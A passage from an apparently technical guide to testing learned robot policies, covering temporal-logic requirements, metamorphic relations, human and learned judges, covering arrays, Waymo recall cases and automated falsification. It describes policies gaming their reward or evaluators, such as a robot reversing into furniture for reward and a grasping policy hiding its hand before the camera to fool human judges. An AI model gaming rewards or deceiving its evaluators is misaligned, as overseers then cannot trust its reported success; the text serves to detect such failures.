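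The distance requirement would catch the reversing robot only if the distance sensor covered its rear. The designers can also require that the number of contacts stay at zero, measured by something other than the robot's own bumper. In a simulator, the physics engine can report contact on any side of the robot, and in a real room engineers could put pressure-sensitive strips on the furniture.

A robot that never moves also has no contacts, so the designers need a requirement for progress, such as "eventually, within 60 seconds, the robot has visited all four quarters of the room". The table applies both requirements to the four imagined drives from the previous section and to a parked robot. The contact counts and room coverage are invented for illustration.

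| Drive | Return | Verdict with a pass mark of 15 | Contacts on any side | Visits all quarters | Verdict on requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, forward | 18 | Pass | 0 | Yes | Pass |
| Fast, forward | 10 | Fail | 4 | Yes | Fail |
| Fast, in reverse | 30 | Pass | 6 | Yes | Fail |
| Fast, in a circle | 30 | Pass | 0 | No | Fail |
| Parked | 0 | Fail | 0 | No | Fail |

The two verdicts differ for the reversing drive and the circling drive, which are the ones that exploit the reward.

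The logic combines requirements joined by "and" by taking the lowest of their robustness values. This works well when all the values are in metres. If one is in metres and another in contacts, the engineer has to rescale them or report them separately, because otherwise the choice of units determines which one counts as the worst.

Taking the minimum also discards information about duration. A robot that presses against a table leg for one second gets the same value as one that presses equally hard for a minute. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) explains that the standard logic cannot express the total time for which a condition holds, and adds an operator that can. An engineer could use it to limit total contact time to two seconds per run. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) replaces the usual measure with one based on averages.

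Readings can also be too far apart in time. If the four distance readings were one second apart, the robot could have moved half a metre between any two of them. Between the readings of 0.4 and 0.15 metres, it could have come within 2.5 centimetres of the furniture and backed away.

### Checks on the final state

Many robot benchmarks use a simpler written criterion that checks only the final state. For the instruction "pick the apple", the check is whether the robot ends the run holding the apple. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (Valle, Segura and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a check does not detect whether the robot dropped or hit something on the way. Testers also have to write a separate check for each instruction.

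Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, surveyed about 150 "verifiers", their word for anything that scores a robot's behaviour. They found that, across the benchmarks that check safety separately from task success, policies that complete more tasks are not safer. One system in the survey, SafeManip, checks rules about the order and timing of events over the whole run, and reports when each violation began and how long it lasted. It takes object positions directly from the simulator. On a physical robot, a tester would have to estimate these from cameras or other sensors, and any errors would carry over into the verdict.

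Written checks can make errors, which few researchers measure. Wan and colleagues mention one exception, a tool called Provael that simulates attacks on robot policies and counts how often the robot enters an unsafe region. It reports the check's error rate alongside the results. On the one policy measured so far, the check counted two of 50 runs as successful attacks although nobody had attacked the robot.

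### Comparing two runs of one policy

A tester who cannot say what path a robot should take may still know how the path should change when the room changes. If the tester swaps left and right in the room, the path should swap left and right too. Metamorphic testing uses such a rule, called a metamorphic relation, as the oracle. Gross and colleagues write it as

r_in(x, y) ⇒ r_out(P(x), P(y))

Here x and y are two test inputs, and P(x) and P(y) are the results of running the system P on them. If the relation r_in holds between the inputs (one room is the mirror image of the other), the relation r_out must hold between the results (one path is the mirror image of the other).

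Mirroring has to cover everything the policy observes and does. *REKI* (2026), which uses mirrored runs as training data for robot arms, flips the camera images, reflects the robot's state and actions through the same plane and, on a robot with two arms, swaps the arms and their wrist cameras. A tester of the example robot would move every piece of furniture to its mirrored position, mirror the robot's starting position and heading, and run the policy again. Suppose the robot swings 0.4 metres to the right to pass a chair in the original room, but only 0.25 metres to the left in the mirrored one. With a tolerance of 0.1 metres, the difference of 0.15 metres breaks the relation, even if the robot touches nothing in either run.

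Trained policies have weaknesses of this sort. In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) extracted simple rules from policies, such as "go north if there is food to the north and no wall". They used symmetries to extend each rule to related situations, then forced the policy to follow the extended rule. If its performance improved, the policy had learned what to do in one situation but not in its mirror image or another related one. They found such weaknesses in 11 simulated environments, six based on Pac-Man and five on highway driving.

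A relation can also concern how a robot is described to its policy. Some policies can control many different bodies and receive a description of the current body as part of their input. *The Robot Is Not Its Description* (2026) took three such policies, all trained to walk, and rewrote the descriptions of 80 simulated robots without changing the robots themselves. The behaviour should have stayed the same, but the performance of all three policies collapsed. On 9, 16 and 11 of the 80 robots respectively, the policies did worse than applying no force to the joints.

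Valle and colleagues tested policies that take camera images and a written instruction as input. They used five relations:

- Replacing the verb in the instruction with a synonym should leave the path unchanged.
- Adding an object far from the target should leave the path unchanged.
- A small change in the lighting should leave the path unchanged.
- Negating the instruction ("don't pick the apple") should change the path by at least a set amount.
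- Moving the target should change the path roughly in proportion to the move.

When the target moves by a distance Δp, the robot's path should change by between α·Δp and β·Δp. For example, if α = 0.5 and β = 2, moving an apple by 10 centimetres should change the path by 5 to 20 centimetres. A smaller change suggests that the robot is ignoring the apple's position, and a larger one suggests that it is overreacting.

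Valle and colleagues measure the difference between two paths with the Fréchet distance. This is the length of the shortest leash that could connect two people throughout their walks if each followed one of the paths without turning back. The walkers may move at any speed, so the measure ignores timing, and a robot that stops for a minute halfway along the correct path still satisfies the relation. Across 9,320 pairs of runs with five policies, two simulated robots and four tasks, the relations revealed several types of failure besides uncompleted tasks. Valle and colleagues still recommend using several relations, choosing the tolerances carefully and combining the relations with checks on the final state.

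### Making the task easier

Another relation is that making a task easier should not turn success into failure. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) attributes this idea to Eniser and colleagues (2022). Gross and colleagues applied it to a standard task in which a cart balances a pole by moving left and right. They found more than 100 cases in which the policy balanced the pole from one starting position but dropped it from an easier one, with the pole closer to upright.

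For the example robot, a tester could take a room that the robot crosses without contact and remove a chair. The path that worked before is still clear, so if the robot now hits a table, it has failed a task that was possible. The tester doesn't need to know the best path through either room to conclude this. The tester can be less certain with the pole, because calling a case "easier" depends on a judgement about the physics.

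### When a broken relation is not a fault

In *Bug or not Bug?*, Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues (2023) tested a small calculator program with 100 random pairs of numbers from 0 to 9. One of their relations was that multiplying both numbers by a constant greater than 1 should increase their sum. It held for 99 percent of the pairs. It failed when both numbers were zero, even though the program was correct, because multiplying zeros leaves their sum at zero.

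In tests of robots and vehicles, altering the input can change which response is correct. Mirroring a street scene, for example, can make writing unreadable. *Evaluating Human Trajectory Prediction with Metamorphic Testing* (2024), which tests software that predicts where people will walk, gives the example of the word "Slow" painted on the road. It avoids the problem by mirroring a simplified map of the scene that has no lettering. Mazouni and colleagues raise a similar concern about tests of driving software that add artificial rain or fog to an image and expect the same steering. The altered image may no longer show the same situation, in which case a different response may be correct.

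A mirror relation can require bad behaviour in a symmetrical room. Suppose a chair stands directly between the example robot and its goal, and the rest of the room is the same on both sides. The mirrored room is then identical to the original, so a deterministic policy takes the same path in both. The relation requires that path to be its own mirror image, so the robot must go straight ahead. A robot that steers around the chair therefore breaks the relation, while one that drives into it satisfies the relation.

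The robot's body may not be symmetrical either. A camera mounted to one side sees a different part of a mirrored room, and a worn left wheel produces a different path. The tester has to decide whether the policy should compensate. Randomness also causes false alarms, so it makes sense to run the original scenario several times first and set the tolerance above the ordinary variation between runs. Duque-Torres and colleagues note that testers still have to separate real faults from unsuitable relations by hand. Their method helps by looking for patterns in the inputs for which a relation fails.

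Metamorphic testing also misses any fault that appears equally in both runs. If the example robot drives backwards around the original room and along the mirrored path in the mirrored room, it still satisfies the relation.

### Comparison with a reference controller

A policy may fail a run because the scenario was impossible, so the tester can give the same scenario to another controller. In work described by Mazouni and colleagues, Steinmetz and colleagues (2022) count a failure as a bug in the policy if another policy would have done better. The other controller can be a conventional program, an older version of the policy or a planning algorithm that is too slow to run on the robot. If it completes the run without breaking a requirement, the failure was avoidable. If it also fails, the tester still doesn't know whether the failure was avoidable, since a better controller might have succeeded.

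Whether a collision counts as avoidable also depends on when the reference controller takes over. Suppose the example robot can brake at 1 metre per second squared. At 0.5 metres per second it needs v²/2a, or 12.5 centimetres, to stop. If a box falls 10 centimetres in front of it, no controller that takes over at that moment can stop in time. But a controller in charge from the start might have avoided the collision by driving more slowly near shelves, since at 0.3 metres per second the robot stops in 4.5 centimetres.

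"Better" must not mean a higher return, because the test would then depend on the reward again. The reversing policy in the robot example earns more reward than a careful reference controller, so the test would find fault with the careful one. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) has this limitation. It calculates how much expected return the policy's action loses compared with the best action in the same situation, and marks the action as unacceptable if the loss exceeds a threshold. The threshold can be set low enough to flag actions that are only slightly worse than the best, or high enough to flag only serious losses. Because the losses are measured in return, the method depends on having a sound reward for the real task.

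Testers can also compare several trained policies and look for situations where they disagree. Mazouni and colleagues describe a system called DeepXplore that does this for networks that steer cars from camera images. When the networks disagree, testers know that at least one answer is worth examining, but not which one is wrong. If all the networks learned from similar data, they may all make the same mistake, and testers would see no disagreement.

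### Human judges

People can often recognise good behaviour that they would struggle to define. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how researchers there and at DeepMind trained a simulated robot to do a backflip. A person watched pairs of short clips and chose the one in each pair that looked more like a backflip. A program fitted a reward function to these choices, and the robot trained on that reward. The person made about 900 choices, which took less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and the resulting backflip was less elegant.

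The same project produced a well-known failure in another simulated task, where a robot was supposed to grasp an object and people judged its attempts on a screen. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be holding the object. Dharna and colleagues attribute this to the single camera angle, which kept the judges from seeing how far the hand was from the object. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

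The judges supplied the training signal, so training favoured whatever looked like a grasp from that angle. A tester who later judged the finished policy from the same angle would have passed it. A second camera would have exposed the failure, as would a measured requirement, such as lifting the object 10 centimetres above the table. The example robot poses a similar risk, because a judge would see it back into the furniture from above but not through its forward-facing camera.

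Human judgement is also slow and expensive, and people disagree. Wan and colleagues describe RoboArena, a project that guards against bias by having people compare the runs of two policies without knowing which is which, and that has collected more than 600 such comparisons. Most researchers treat human verdicts as the correct answer when they evaluate other oracles, but Wan and colleagues found that these researchers rarely report how often the people are wrong. Wan and colleagues recommend also publishing how often two people agree.

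### Learned success detectors

Developers increasingly use neural networks to judge runs because people are slow at it. A learned success detector works like the reward models in the previous section, but its output determines whether a run passed. It can judge thousands of runs at little cost.

In their survey, Wan and colleagues compare judges on availability, meaning how cheap, early and frequent their verdicts are, and credibility, meaning how much a high score reveals about the task. They found that credibility tends to fall as availability rises. Human verdicts are the closest to what people want from the task but cost the most. Scores that come from the policy itself, such as its confidence in its own actions, cost almost nothing, but they make poor oracles because a policy can be confident while failing.

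Learned detectors make mistakes that people would not. Wan and colleagues cite a study in which leading commercial models that take images and text classified a failed attempt to open a drawer as a success. For a tester, this kind of error is worse than rejecting a good run, because the failure goes unrecorded. An overall accuracy figure combines both kinds of error, so Wan and colleagues ask developers to report them separately.

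They also want developers to report the number and kind of runs behind an accuracy figure. Some published figures rest on about 100 clips. If a detector agrees with people on 90 of 100 clips, its true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 83 to 94 percent. The type of video matters too. One detector's accuracy differed by eight percentage points between recordings of real robots and videos of the same tasks generated by a neural network.

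The biggest difficulty arises when the detector also supplied the reward, as in the *CriticHack* experiments with the cabinet drawers. The detector's accuracy on ordinary runs is then higher than its accuracy on the trained policy's runs. Wan and colleagues found that researchers had hardly studied this problem in robots.

Their proposal is to score the runs again with a panel of detectors that the policy never trained on. At each stage of training, the tester takes the runs that the training detector passed and reports the share that the panel rejects. The tester can also measure how much of the improvement is real. Let Δ_proxy be the rise in the training detector's score between the first and last versions of the policy, and Δ_panel the rise in the panel's score. The fraction of the gain that the panel confirms is

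Δ_panel / Δ_proxy

Suppose the training detector's average score rises from 0.40 to 0.80, while the panel's rises from 0.45 to 0.55. The ratio is 0.10/0.40, so the panel's score rose by a quarter as much as the training score. A negative ratio would mean that the panel's score fell while the training score rose. Wan and colleagues advise reporting both differences along with the ratio, because the ratio becomes unreliable when Δ_proxy, the change in the training score, is small.

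The panel is only useful if its errors differ from those of the training detector. Several networks that use the same camera view may all mistake a hand in front of an object for a grasp, so it makes sense to include a judge with other information, such as a contact sensor or the simulator's record of object positions. Engineers also have to keep the panel out of development. If they repeatedly adjust the training and choose the version that the panel scores highest, they also select for the panel's mistakes.

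## Choosing scenarios, including reversed motion

Even with a sound test oracle, test engineers will not discover that the example robot backs into furniture unless some run puts furniture behind it. A furnished room allows far more situations than anyone can simulate, so they must choose a manageable number. They start from the operating domain, the range of conditions in which the designers intend the machine to work. From this they derive scenarios, which are test situations defined by parameters such as starting position and slope.

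### Turning the operating domain into a table

Suppose the designers intend the example robot for furnished rooms with people in them, on ordinary indoor floors and ramps of up to 5 degrees. An engineer breaks this description into factors, which are things that can vary between runs, and picks a few levels for each. The table shows an invented set of eight factors with four levels each.

| Factor | Levels |
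|---|---|
| Starting velocity | 0.5 m/s forward; at rest; 0.1 m/s in reverse; 0.5 m/s in reverse |
| Where the nearest object is | In front; left; right; behind |
| Distance to that object | 0.10 m; 0.15 m; 0.5 m; 2 m |
| What the object is | Table leg; box; person's foot; second robot |
| How the object moves | Not at all; towards the robot; away from it; across its path |
| Slope, as the robot faces | Level; 5° up; 5° down; 5° sideways |
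| Floor | Wood; tile; thin carpet; thick carpet |
| Layout | Open floor; furnished room; corridor; dead end too narrow to turn in |

The distances of 0.10 and 0.15 metres are boundary values because they lie on either side of the 0.125 metres the robot needs to stop from its top speed. If it starts at top speed 0.15 metres from a stationary object in its path, it must begin braking within 0.05 seconds to avoid contact. From 2 metres it has almost four seconds to react, so a slow response would go unnoticed. The 5-degree ramp limit needs boundary values too, so the engineer could add four runs, uphill and downhill at 4.9 and 5.1 degrees. Above 5 degrees the robot is outside its operating domain, so the requirement changes from crossing the ramp to stopping safely.

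The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) describes a similar process for automated cars in *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (ISO 34502, 2022). It defines a risk factor as a condition that raises the probability or severity of harm, and a critical scenario as one with at least one risk factor. It recommends two separate analyses to find hazards. The first examines situations and considers only general physical limits, such as a sensor's field of view, so engineers can reuse much of it for other products. The second examines the system's particular weaknesses, such as objects that its machine-learning software fails to recognise.

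For the example robot, the first analysis suggests tests with objects behind the robot, where its bumper cannot detect them. The second suggests tests that start with the robot moving backwards, because the reward function rewards reversing as much as driving forward.

### The number of combinations

Eight factors with four levels each give 4⁸, or 65,536, combinations. At 30 seconds of simulation each, running them all takes about 23 days, and the engineer has to start again whenever the policy changes. More computers would shorten the wait, but a ninth factor with four levels would raise the total to about 91 days.

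A table leg doesn't move, which rules out three of the 16 pairings of object and motion. Each of the three appears in 4⁶, or 4,096, combinations, so removing them leaves 53,248 combinations, or about 18.5 days of testing.

Other combinations can occur, but the robot cannot pass them. For example, a robot reversing at 0.5 metres per second that can brake at no more than 1 metre per second squared cannot avoid a stationary box 10 centimetres behind it. The engineer can drop such a scenario or change its pass criterion. If the robot brakes at that rate at once, it hits the box at √(0.5² − 2 × 1 × 0.1), or about 0.22 metres per second, so a higher contact speed would show that it braked late or not at all.

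### Covering every pair of levels

Pairwise testing requires far fewer tests than trying every combination. The engineer chooses tests so that each level of each factor appears at least once with each level of every other factor. Eight factors form 28 pairs. With four levels per factor, each pair has 16 combinations of levels, which makes 448 combinations to cover. Each test covers 28 of them, so the engineer needs at least 448/28 = 16 tests.

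Sixteen tests are not enough for eight factors, however. They could cover every pair of levels only if no pair appeared twice. Each level in a given test would then have to appear in exactly three of the other 15 tests, and none of those 15 could share two levels with the given test. Each factor therefore uses up a different three of the 15 tests, which leaves room for only five factors.

Mathematicians call such a list a covering array. *Covering and Radius-covering Arrays*, by Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, gives tables of the best sizes known. For eight factors at four levels, it lists a lower limit of 19 tests and an array of 22 tests. The smallest possible size is unknown, which NIST, the US standards institute, says is normal for covering arrays. The 22 tests take 11 minutes to simulate.

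Finding an array of the published size can take some work, because the standard online tables gave each array's size and a hint about its construction, but not the array itself (Grömping, 2026, *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables*). The tables went offline in 2025 after Colbourn retired, although copies survive. Grömping has been programming many of the constructions for the statistics language R.

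A standard array also includes impossible combinations. The array of 22 tests must contain each of the three impossible pairings at least once, so at least three of its tests have a moving table leg. Deleting one of those tests would also delete its other 27 pairs, some of which may not appear in any other test. It is better to replace the impossible level with a possible one, recount the pairs and add tests for any that are missing.

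### What pairwise coverage misses

Pairwise testing covers every combination of two listed levels from different factors. In May 2026, for example, the driverless-taxi company Waymo recalled software because its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). A pairwise list with road speed and flooding among its factors would include a flooded lane on a faster road.

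The 22 tests can miss a fault that requires three conditions. Suppose the example robot rolls backwards only on a tiled uphill ramp, and this matters only when something is behind it. The eight factors form 56 groups of three, with 64 combinations of levels in each, or 3,584 triples. Twenty-two tests can cover at most 22 × 56 = 1,232 of them, about a third. According to Colbourn and colleagues, covering every triple takes at least 76 tests, and the best array they list has 88, which would take 44 minutes. Their best array for covering every combination of levels from any four factors has 508 tests and would take a little over four hours.

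Faults of this sort occur in practice. NHTSA (2024), the US road safety regulator, recorded a recall of 672 Waymo driving systems that could fail to avoid a pole or similar object. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists three conditions that all had to hold: the object stood within the road's boundaries with no hard road edge on the map between it and the driving surface, the software had given the object a low "damage score", and the object was in the car's intended path. A tester cannot set the damage score directly, because the software assigns it, so they would have to try different objects until one received a low score.

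The way an engineer divides the domain into factors can also exclude a combination. A recall from July 2026 concerned cars that might drive at speed into freeway construction zones. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this partly to the cars wrongly prioritising avoiding other freeway hazards. If a table has a single factor called "hazard", with a construction zone as one level and debris as another, no scenario can contain both, so even running every scenario in the table would miss the conflict.

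### Weighting by exposure and severity

A covering array gives equal weight to a level floor and a ramp. It makes sense to spend any remaining test time on situations that arise often or could do serious harm. One simple way to rank them is to multiply exposure, meaning how often a situation arises, by a score for the severity of a failure.

Suppose the engineer has an hour, enough for 120 runs. The pairwise list takes 22, assuming that its repair added none, and the extra ramp tests take four. That leaves 94 runs to share among three groups of scenarios, with invented weights:

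| Situation | Times a week | Severity | Product | Extra runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving forward near furniture | 90 | 1 | 90 | 36 |
| Reversing near furniture | 9 | 5 | 45 | 18 |
| Rolling back towards a person | 1 | 100 | 100 | 40 |

The severity scores are a matter of judgement, while the exposure figures depend on what the policy does. If the engineer measured exposure on an older robot that drove forward, reversing near furniture would look rare, but a new policy that has learned to reverse everywhere would do it often. The engineer should therefore recalculate exposure from runs of the policy under test and set a minimum number of test runs for every situation, however rare it seems.

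### Reversed motion

Designers can easily assume, without noticing, that a machine travels in the direction it faces. The table lists seven tests of this and related assumptions, each with a set-up for the example robot.

| Test | Set-up | Hidden assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The robot reverses | Start it in a dead end with a box behind it | Its sensors cover the direction of travel, and its reward distinguishes forward from reverse |
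| It rolls back on a slope | Start it at rest, facing up a 5° ramp | It moves only as the policy commands |
| A command has the wrong sign | Multiply the speed command by −1 during a run | The policy and the motor software agree on which sign means forward |
| Motor polarity is swapped | Reverse the connections of one motor, then both | The robot's wiring matches the simulated robot's |
| The layout is mirrored | Swap left and right in the whole room | Training included left and right equally often |
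| Another vehicle reverses | Have a second robot back towards it | Other vehicles drive forward, as most did in training |
| An object faces one way and moves another | Pull a toy truck backwards across the room | An object's front shows where it is going |

For the first test, hand calculations have already shown that the reward does not depend on direction. Checking the sensor placement requires a real or simulated run that measures contact at the back of the robot.

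The slope test is sensitive to small delays. On a 5-degree ramp, gravity accelerates a free-rolling robot at about 0.85 metres per second squared, ignoring friction and the inertia of the wheels. If the motors take half a second to respond, the robot rolls back 11 centimetres and reaches 0.43 metres per second. The example reward function also rewards this movement. A wheel sensor that measures speed without direction would give the policy no sign that the robot was rolling backwards.

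A wrong sign in the software and swapped wiring produce different symptoms. The robot steers by driving its two wheels at different speeds. If the software flips the sign of the speed command, the robot drives backwards but still turns correctly. Swapping the polarity of both motors also reverses its turns, while swapping the polarity of only one makes it spin on the spot when it should drive straight.

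Reversed steering is particularly dangerous because each correction increases the error. Suppose the policy corrects half of its heading error at each step. An error of 10 degrees should shrink to 5 and then 2.5 degrees, but with the steering reversed it grows to 15 and then 22.5.

A sensible pass criterion for reversed motion is that the robot stops within a short distance; the policy does not need to finish its task. The stop would probably come from a runtime monitor, a separate component that watches the policy and overrides it when a limit is near. The monitor could compare the commanded direction with the direction measured by a motion sensor. On a physical robot, the engineer can first run the test with the wheels off the floor.

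The mirrored-layout test compares two runs, as described in the previous section. It swaps left and right but not forward and backward, so it can supplement the other tests but not replace them. For the last two tests, it helps to count how often reversing vehicles and towed objects appear in the training runs. If either never appears, the policy has had no chance to learn about it.

UN Regulation No. 138 covers the warning sounds of quiet vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, describes a proposal to add definitions of "bi-directional vehicles" and "forward direction" to the regulation, along with test conditions for such vehicles. A tester of a vehicle that can drive either way round also has to define which direction is forward before writing "reverse" in a scenario table.

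### The towed pickup truck

On 11 December 2023, in Phoenix, Arizona, a tow truck was pulling a pickup truck backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was improperly driving straight along a shared turn lane in the middle of the road, and the pickup stuck out into the lane to its right. A driverless Waymo car approached from behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

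This account comes from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the company's filing with the federal regulator. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody. Neither car was carrying passengers, according to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024). The recall affected 444 vehicles. Waymo installed corrected software between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024, so every vehicle had the fix before the company filed the report in February.

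The filing describes the defect in terms of the towed vehicle's rearmost axle, which holds the steerable front wheels when a tow truck pulls a pickup backwards. If those wheels point to one side, the pickup can travel at a constant angle, offset from the tow truck. Waymo's software might then predict the pickup's motion incorrectly.

This was a motion-prediction error, and it shows that a driving system can mispredict the path of an object that faces one way and moves another. The case is not evidence of reward hacking, because the filing does not attribute the error to a reward function and lists the cause as "NR" (not reported).

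A scenario table with a single factor for another vehicle's direction can't describe a vehicle that faces one way and moves another. An engineer can instead use two factors, one for where the vehicle faces and one for where it moves. With four directions for each, there are 16 combinations, of which four are ordinary driving, four are reversing and eight are sideways motion. A pairwise list would include all 16, including one in which a vehicle faces the car behind while moving away from it. The list might still miss the Phoenix case, in which the truck also stayed at an angle and straddled two lanes. The filing doesn't list the scenarios Waymo had tested, so it is unclear whether the company had tried anything similar.

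Waymo calls such encounters "exceptionally rare", so weighting scenarios by exposure would give them few runs. But the two collisions were not independent, because both cars met the same tow truck within minutes and made the same kind of contact with it. When testing a fleet, the engineer should count how many machines might meet the same situation before anyone can intervene.

### Coverage of parameters, states and behaviours

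Engineers judge whether a list of scenarios is long enough by its coverage, which is the share of a stated set of situations that the tests have exercised. Pairwise coverage works for factors with a few distinct levels. For continuous quantities, *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes measures of how well the tests fill the parameter space.

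One measure lays a grid over the space and finds the distance d from each grid point to the nearest test. With n grid points at a spacing of δ, the coverage is

C = 1 − (1/δ) × Σ min(d, δ) / n

where the sum runs over all the grid points. Take slopes from 0 to 5 degrees, with a grid point at every degree, and suppose the engineer has tested 0, 1 and 2 degrees. The distances for the six points are 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the formula counts the last two as 1. Coverage is 1 − 3/6, or 0.5. A test at 4 degrees raises it to 0.67. A finer grid gives a more thorough measure but takes more computation.

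A second measure, star discrepancy, detects tests that bunch together. It is the largest difference, over all regions, between the share of tests in a region and that region's share of the whole space. Suppose starting velocities range from 0.5 metres per second in reverse to 0.5 forward, and 18 of 20 tests start forward. The forward half of the range then holds 90 percent of the tests, a difference of 0.4. Coverage is 1 minus the star discrepancy, so it can be at most 0.6.

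State coverage measures which states the machine reached during testing, whereas the previous two measures describe what the tester set up. An engineer might divide a 4 by 5 metre room into 80 squares and distinguish eight headings and three kinds of travel (forward, stationary and reverse), giving 1,920 states. If the robot never reverses during the tests, coverage cannot exceed two-thirds, and the engineer can see from the unvisited states that reversing was not tested.

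Some of the 1,920 states may be unreachable, for example because a sofa is in the way, so testing until coverage reaches 100 percent could go on forever. Corso and colleagues describe a stopping rule based on growth, the increase in coverage per added test. If 100 more tests raise coverage from 0.60 to 0.62, growth is 0.0002 per test, and the engineer may decide to stop. But growth also falls when new tests resemble old ones, so it makes sense to try a different kind of starting condition before stopping.

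Behaviour coverage groups runs by what the machine did. The engineer chooses a few measurements of a run, such as distance driven and time spent near furniture, and counts how many combinations of values the tests have produced. This can reveal that 500 different rooms all led to the same drive along a wall, which parameter coverage would not show.

Each of these measures depends on what the engineer chose to list. If the parameters leave out the direction of travel, tests that always start with forward motion can score 100 percent. Without direction, the room has 640 states instead of 1,920, and a robot that drives only forward can visit them all. If the behaviour map records distance but not direction, the fast forward drive and the reversing drive fall in the same cell whenever they spend the same time near furniture. The omission doesn't lower any of the three percentages, because the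 missing item is absent from both the count and the total.

Engineers have to look outside the list for the factors it lacks. Incident reports are one source, and the Phoenix collision suggests a factor that many tables might lack. Automated search can find unexpected combinations, but only among the parameters that engineers allow it to vary.

### Reusable test suites

Good scenarios take effort to find, so engineers would like to reuse them on the next version of a policy. However, tests found by attacking one policy may not suit another. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* proposes using a group of policies to choose a varied set of tests, each of which many policies fail but at least one passes.

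The difficulty score is the share of policies that fail a test, so a test that 12 of 15 policies fail scores 0.8. If all of them fail, the score is 0, because the test may be impossible. To keep the tests varied, the method sorts them into cells by how differently the policies behave and how confident they are in their actions, then keeps the highest-scoring test in each cell.

The researchers trained more than 100 policies for each of four simple video games, and counted a test as failed if the game ended within ten steps. They applied the method to failures that an existing testing tool had found by attacking a single policy. Depending on the game, the group of policies could confirm only 38 to 89 percent of those failures as solvable. Tests chosen using 15 policies made 20 other policies fail more often than tests chosen using one policy, by about 5 to 17 percentage points. Adding policies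 to the selecting group increased the computation proportionally, but each addition improved the tests less.

Sorting into cells generally made the tests more varied. In Space Invaders, the tests chosen this way produced about 31 distinct observations each, compared with 2.3 for the 2,500 hardest tests. In Breakout, where the player has only three actions and nothing is random, sorting made the tests slightly less varied.

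These results came from games, and nobody has shown that the gains carry over to physical machines. The method can also discard tests that reveal unintended behaviour. Suppose all 15 policies for the example robot learned from the original reward, and all of them reverse into a chair that a careful robot would avoid. That test scores zero, so the method discards it, even though it exposes a serious fault in every policy. Including a careful reference controller in the group would prevent this. An engineer can also keep a separate list of tests that every policy failed and examine them by hand.

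### Standards and vehicle rules

Published standards now cover scenario-based testing of road vehicles, and a UN regulation is forthcoming. ISO 34502, still in its first edition (November 2022), describes how engineers start from safety objectives, choose critical scenarios and turn them into concrete tests, which they assign to suitable test platforms. An annex covers random testing to find unknown critical scenarios. The standard applies only to limited-access highways, so it does not cover a road with a shared turn lane, like the one in Phoenix.

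The standard requires engineers to use it together with ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). ISO 21448 covers hazards caused by a system's inadequate specification or performance rather than by a malfunction. If the example robot were a car, a reward that favours reversing into furniture would be a problem of this kind. Swapped motor wiring would be a malfunction, which a separate series, ISO 26262, covers. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 remains current, and ISO began studying a working draft of its successor on 3 July 2026. A committee is also reviewing ISO's *Earth moving machinery — Safety of the intended functionality*, a draft that extends the approach to construction machines.

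A UN vehicle forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries concerned on 30 July, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, so the earliest it could come into force is the end of January 2027.

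Manufacturers will largely have to justify their own choice of scenarios, because the regulation does not supply a fixed set for a vehicle to pass. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), it relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring after release and a safety case (a reasoned argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a parallel set of global rules that calls for virtual, track and real-world testing.

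The drafters also had to decide what belongs on a list. One annex describes animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. In May 2026 an expert from Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". Some other experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the matter to a later meeting.

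## Searching automatically for failures

If the example robot passes a chair with 5 centimetres to spare, an engineer would naturally move the chair a little and try again. A program can do this thousands of times overnight. Corso and colleagues survey many such programs, most of which repeat the same four steps:

1. Propose a scenario.
2. Run the policy in it, usually in a simulator.
3. Score how near the run came to breaking a requirement.
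4. Use the scores so far to propose a scenario that may come nearer.

The loop ends when a run breaks the requirement or the computing time runs out. The programs treat the policy as a black box, so they only need to be able to run it.

Random testing leaves out steps 3 and 4. If a policy fails in one scenario out of 10,000, random testing needs 10,000 runs on average to find a failure, which takes about three and a half days at 30 seconds a run.

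### Falsification

Falsification is an automated search for a scenario in which the policy violates a written requirement. The robustness value described earlier suits this search, because it is negative when a run breaks the requirement and small when the run nearly does. The program therefore looks for the scenario with the lowest value:

x* = argmin over x of ρ(f(x))

Here x is the scenario, including anything that happens during the run, such as a person's movements. The resulting run is f(x), and ρ is its robustness value.

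Suppose the example robot must stay more than 0.2 metres from the furniture, and the program may move one chair. At first the robot passes the chair at 0.6 metres, so the value is 0.4. Moving the chair 10 centimetres to the left raises the value to 0.45, and moving it 10 centimetres to the right lowers it to 0.3. The program keeps the move to the right and repeats the process until the value falls below zero.

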